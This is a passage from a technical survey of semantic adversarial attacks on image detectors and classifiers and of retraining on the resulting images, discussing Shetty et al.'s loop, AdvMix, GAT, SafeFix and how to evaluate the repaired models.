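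A part-based synthesizer allows a finer test of misleading appearance. The tester restores the original appearance code of one part at a time, which takes 15 detector runs for 15 parts. If restoring only the head makes the detector output "person" again, the head's new appearance was necessary for the error. If no single restoration does this, several parts may each be enough to cause the error. The tester can check by starting from the original object and applying the new codes one part at a time. The codes combine surface color and lighting, so the tester has to vary hue and brightness directly in the pixels to separate their effects.

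This explains one image. To find out whether the weakness is general, the tester applies the same change to new objects chosen without looking at the detector's answers. Suppose a white coat makes the detector mislabel 60 of 200 other dogs near sheep, but it mislabels only 10 of their 200 synthesis controls. The white coat accounts for about 25 percentage points of error in such scenes. A few dozen real photographs of white dogs among sheep would show whether the problem also occurs outside generated images. The same check works for causes suggested by other tools, such as the spurious features that Detect flags.

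### The retraining loop

Shetty and colleagues also used their search to make training images. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take photographs from the training set and choose one or two suitable objects in each.
2. Search for an appearance, and if desired a position, that makes the current detector fail.
3. Give the edited object its original class as the label.
4. Mix the new images with the original photographs.
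5. Fine-tune the detector, which means training it further from its current weights. On COCO, Shetty and colleagues adjusted only the last two layers, for 50 passes through the data.
6. Attack the fine-tuned detector to get new images, and return to step 4.

The original photographs in step 4 help stop the detector from getting worse at ordinary objects. Extra training can help by itself, so Shetty and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on real photographs alone. They tested all versions on real photographs from COCO, VOC and UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual relationships and settings. No version was trained on UnRel. The table gives mAP.

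| Training of YOLOv3 | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 46.1 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuned on real photographs only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Unconstrained appearance codes | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Replacement with the worst template | 46.2 | 66.8 | 39.2 |
| Semantic search, one object, random templates | 46.5 | 67.1 | 39.2 |
| Semantic search, one object, hard templates | 46.6 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
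| The same, with position | 46.7 | 67.3 | 39.4 |
| Two objects, one round | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
| Two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and two objects, one round | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

Compared with fine-tuning on real photographs, one round of retraining raised mAP by 0.7 points on COCO, 0.5 on VOC and 1.0 on UnRel, and four rounds raised it by 0.9, 0.8 and 2.0. Some of the gain after the first round may come from longer training, because the table doesn't include a detector that went through four rounds on real photographs alone.

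AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of distortions to whole images, did almost as well as the four rounds and needs no synthesizer. The stronger argument for semantic images is that they add to AutoAugment's gains. AutoAugment alone added 0.8, 0.7 and 1.6 points to the fine-tuned baseline. One round with two objects added another 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1, about as much as it had added without AutoAugment, so the two methods seem to correct largely different errors.

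The table doesn't include the variation between training runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be noise. But every version trained with the convex hull beat the fine-tuned baseline on all three test sets, so a small real gain is likely. The constraint also seems to matter, because unconstrained codes gave lower scores than using no synthetic images.

More severe attacks did not always make better training data. For a detector trained on VOC, five rounds with one edited object raised mAP from 74.0 to 75.0 on VOC and from 42.9 to 45.0 on UnRel. With two edited objects, the scores were 74.0 and 44.3. A search aimed only at making objects disappear raised mAP from 50.7 to 51.4 on BDD100k street scenes and from 34.7 to 35.1 on D2-City, which shows Chinese streets. When the search was also aimed at causing wrong labels, the scores were 50.8 and 34.6.

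In their supplement, Shetty and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy by 20% on the real objects people had judged least typical, and by 5% on those with a typicality of 4. The 20% figure is based on few objects, but one would expect the least typical objects to gain more.

### Pixel-norm images as training data

Shetty and colleagues also made training images with a pixel-norm attack on one object, at ε = 8/255, and fine-tuned with the same settings.

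| Added training images | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| L∞ attack on one object | 46.3 | 66.8 | 38.4 |
| Semantic attack on one object | 46.7 | 67.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the L∞ images gave no clear benefit on real photographs. The training was a mild form of adversarial training, since it adjusted only the last layers and added the attacked images to the training set instead of regenerating them for every batch. The supplement doesn't report how the resulting detector performed under PGD, the test where L∞ images should help most. Semantic training brought a small gain under PGD, of at most 2.0 points.

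### AdvMix

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, train a classifier on the worst appearance that a StyleGAN can give each image. Their method, AdvMix, splits the image's latent code into a coarse part z∥, which may affect the label, and a fine part z⊥ (mainly colour), which the method assumes does not. Training solves

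min over θ of the average of [ max over z̃⊥ of J(θ, G(z∥, z̃⊥), y) ],

where G is the generator. This has the same form as adversarial training with pixel noise, but the inner search changes the fine code instead of the pixels.

AdvMix first finds a latent code that reproduces each training photograph. During training, it replaces the fine part of this code with the fine part from a random image, then adjusts that part by gradient steps while keeping it close to its starting point. It stops when the classifier fails on the resulting image or after trying five starting points.

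On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, AdvMix raised the accuracy of a smile classifier from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removed about a fifth of its errors. Swapping the fine code at random, with no search, gave 90.36%. On three other facial attributes, AdvMix improved on ordinary training by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Training against L∞ noise of 4/255 lowered accuracy on these attributes by similar amounts but raised smile accuracy to 91.11%. Gowal and colleagues say that such training consistently reduces accuracy, but their smile result contradicts this.

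An experiment with coloured digits shows when the search is worth doing. Each digit's colour was a clue to its class in the training images but random in the test images. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGANs on red, green and blue digits in different proportions, then used each to train a simple linear classifier. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the test images.

| Digits used to train the StyleGAN | Random swaps | AdvMix |
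|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Random sampling works better than the search when green and blue are common, but it almost never produces them when they are very rare. The search still does, because the classifier fails on them.

Whether an altered image keeps its label depends on the task. Changing the fine code can add make-up to a face, which is harmless for a smile detector but would teach a lipstick detector the wrong answer. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always know which variations affect a label.

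### Generative adversarial training

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues also change StyleGAN's coarse settings, which can alter the viewpoint or the furniture in a room. They argue that such changes don't affect the label if the search is short. Their method (GAT) generates new images instead of encoding photographs. It changes a few neighbouring layers at a time and discards any image that takes 10 or more steps to fool the model. Half of the training images are adversarial and half are clean.

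In the human study, people gave the intended label to 98.7% of the images with changed style settings. GAT raised accuracy on clean scene images from 88.9% to 89.5%, and an object detector's average precision from 39.0% to 40.2%. The main results include no model trained on ordinary StyleGAN images, so they don't show how much of these gains came from the search.

Poursaeed and colleagues then tested the scene classifier on attacks that were not used in its training, and compared it with classifiers trained in other ways. The perceptual attack limits changes to the image, as measured by LPIPS. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

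| Training | Clean images | GAT's attack | PGD | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

Each classifier did better than the other three on the attack it had trained against. The GAT classifier generalized well to the other attacks, but its accuracy on them was 28.9% to 52.3%, far below the 78.4% it reached on its own. A developer who tested it only on its own attack would greatly overestimate its robustness.

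### Results from 2025 and 2026

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from groups of images instead of single failures. A vision-language model lists attributes such as colour and texture, and a second model assigns every validation image a value for each. The method flags values that appear in under 5% of the images and on which the classifier's accuracy is at least one point below average. ControlNet then generates versions of training images that have a flagged value but keep the original edges. A vision-language model keeps only the images that show the new value and still match their original label, and the method retrains the classifier on the enlarged training set.

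A ResNet-18 classifying ten ImageNet classes did poorly on pink objects and fabric textures. Adding 100 edited images to about 10,400 photographs raised its accuracy on pink objects from 69.90% to 74.76% and on fabric from 65.85% to 75.61%. Accuracy on objects with rocks in the background, which the edits had not targeted, stayed the same.

The percentages correspond to five more correct answers out of 103 for pink and, most likely, four more out of 41 for fabric. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation images to choose the groups and to score the repair. A small group that scored badly partly by chance tends to score better with any retrained model, so these figures probably overstate the repair.

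Their most useful result for a tester is that adding images of a rare hair color helped only where the classifier was already doing poorly. A CLIP classifier that judged whether people wore lipstick did poorly on people with yellow hair, and adding images of yellow-haired people raised its accuracy on them by 5.14 points. Red hair was also rare, but the classifier had no particular trouble with it, and adding images of red-haired people lowered its accuracy on them by 0.81 points.

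Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train classifiers entirely on images from a diffusion model. Whenever accuracy on real validation images stops improving, their method generates more images and steers them towards high entropy,

H = −Σ_c f(x)_c log f(x)_c,

where f(x)_c is the classifier's probability for class c. With two classes, H is 0.69 when the classifier is split evenly and 0.06 when it is 99% sure. The method therefore looks for images on which the classifier is unsure, while an attack looks for images on which it is wrong.

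On ImageNet, training on 640,000 images generated with feedback gave a better classifier than training on 13 million generated without it. The hard images changed during training. Early images of school buses had odd colours, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Stronger steering improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, probably because the method was selecting harmful outliers.

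The best classifier trained on synthetic images reached 55.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 82.6% for one trained on real photographs. It also did worse on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A (13.4% against 29.4%), but better on sketches (36.0% against 32.5%) and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions (57.2% against 44.6%).

Synthetic images also help against pixel noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that adversarial training on CIFAR and ImageNet improves with diffusion-generated images, and improves further when the classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal features. The case for training on images from semantic attacks on text-guided generators is less developed. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* only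 suggests that its images could serve as training data.

### What retraining can teach by mistake

If a search turns an apple into something people would call an orange, step 3 of the loop still labels it "apple". The detector then learns to label real oranges as apples. A second attack with the same generator would not reveal the mistake, because it would also treat "apple" as the right answer for such images. People should therefore check whether the labels are correct in a sample of the training images, and the developer should discard the kinds of edit that often produce wrong labels.

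When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images from the AC-GAN search by Song and colleagues, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.5% to 98.2% for digits, from 97.8% to 96.4% for house numbers and from 98.0% to 96.9% for faces. They blame poor image quality. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since people in one of Song's tests had rejected the intended class for about 16% of the house numbers. Automatic filters only partly solve these problems. In SafeFix, the vision-language filter added 0.06 to 0.34 points to the accuracy of a ResNet trained on the edited faces.

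A retrained detector can learn to use generation flaws as cues. In the loop by Shetty and colleagues, every edited object sits on an inpainted patch, so a detector could learn that a faint seam marks an object. The developer can make this cue useless by inpainting some empty patches of background and leaving them unlabelled. Adding plain reconstructions of objects from every class also helps, because smears are then no longer associated with particular classes or colours. The tester can check for the problem by running the retrained detector on inpainted scenes with no object in them and counting the false boxes.

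### Testing the retrained model

Failures used for training can no longer serve as a test. If a detector failed on all 200 images before retraining and on 20 afterwards, it may have learned those 200 images and little else. Before retraining, the tester should set aside some of the photographs and some of the guiding templates for testing, since the detector could otherwise pass the test by memorising the templates' colours.

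The tester then repeats the search against the new model, because the images that fooled the old one are no longer the hardest. When Dunn and colleagues did this with digits, their generator could still fool the model after 30 rounds of retraining. GAT's results show why the tester should then try a different kind of attack.

Testing on real photographs that were not used to make any decisions gives the best evidence that a repair worked. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images to decide when to generate more data, so they also tested the classifier on ImageNet's 1.3 million real training photographs, which it had never trained on. It classified 55.7% of these correctly, slightly more than for the validation images, so it had not overfitted to the validation set. A tester should report accuracy on such unused photographs for both the group the repair targeted and the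 other groups, since a repair can lower accuracy elsewhere.
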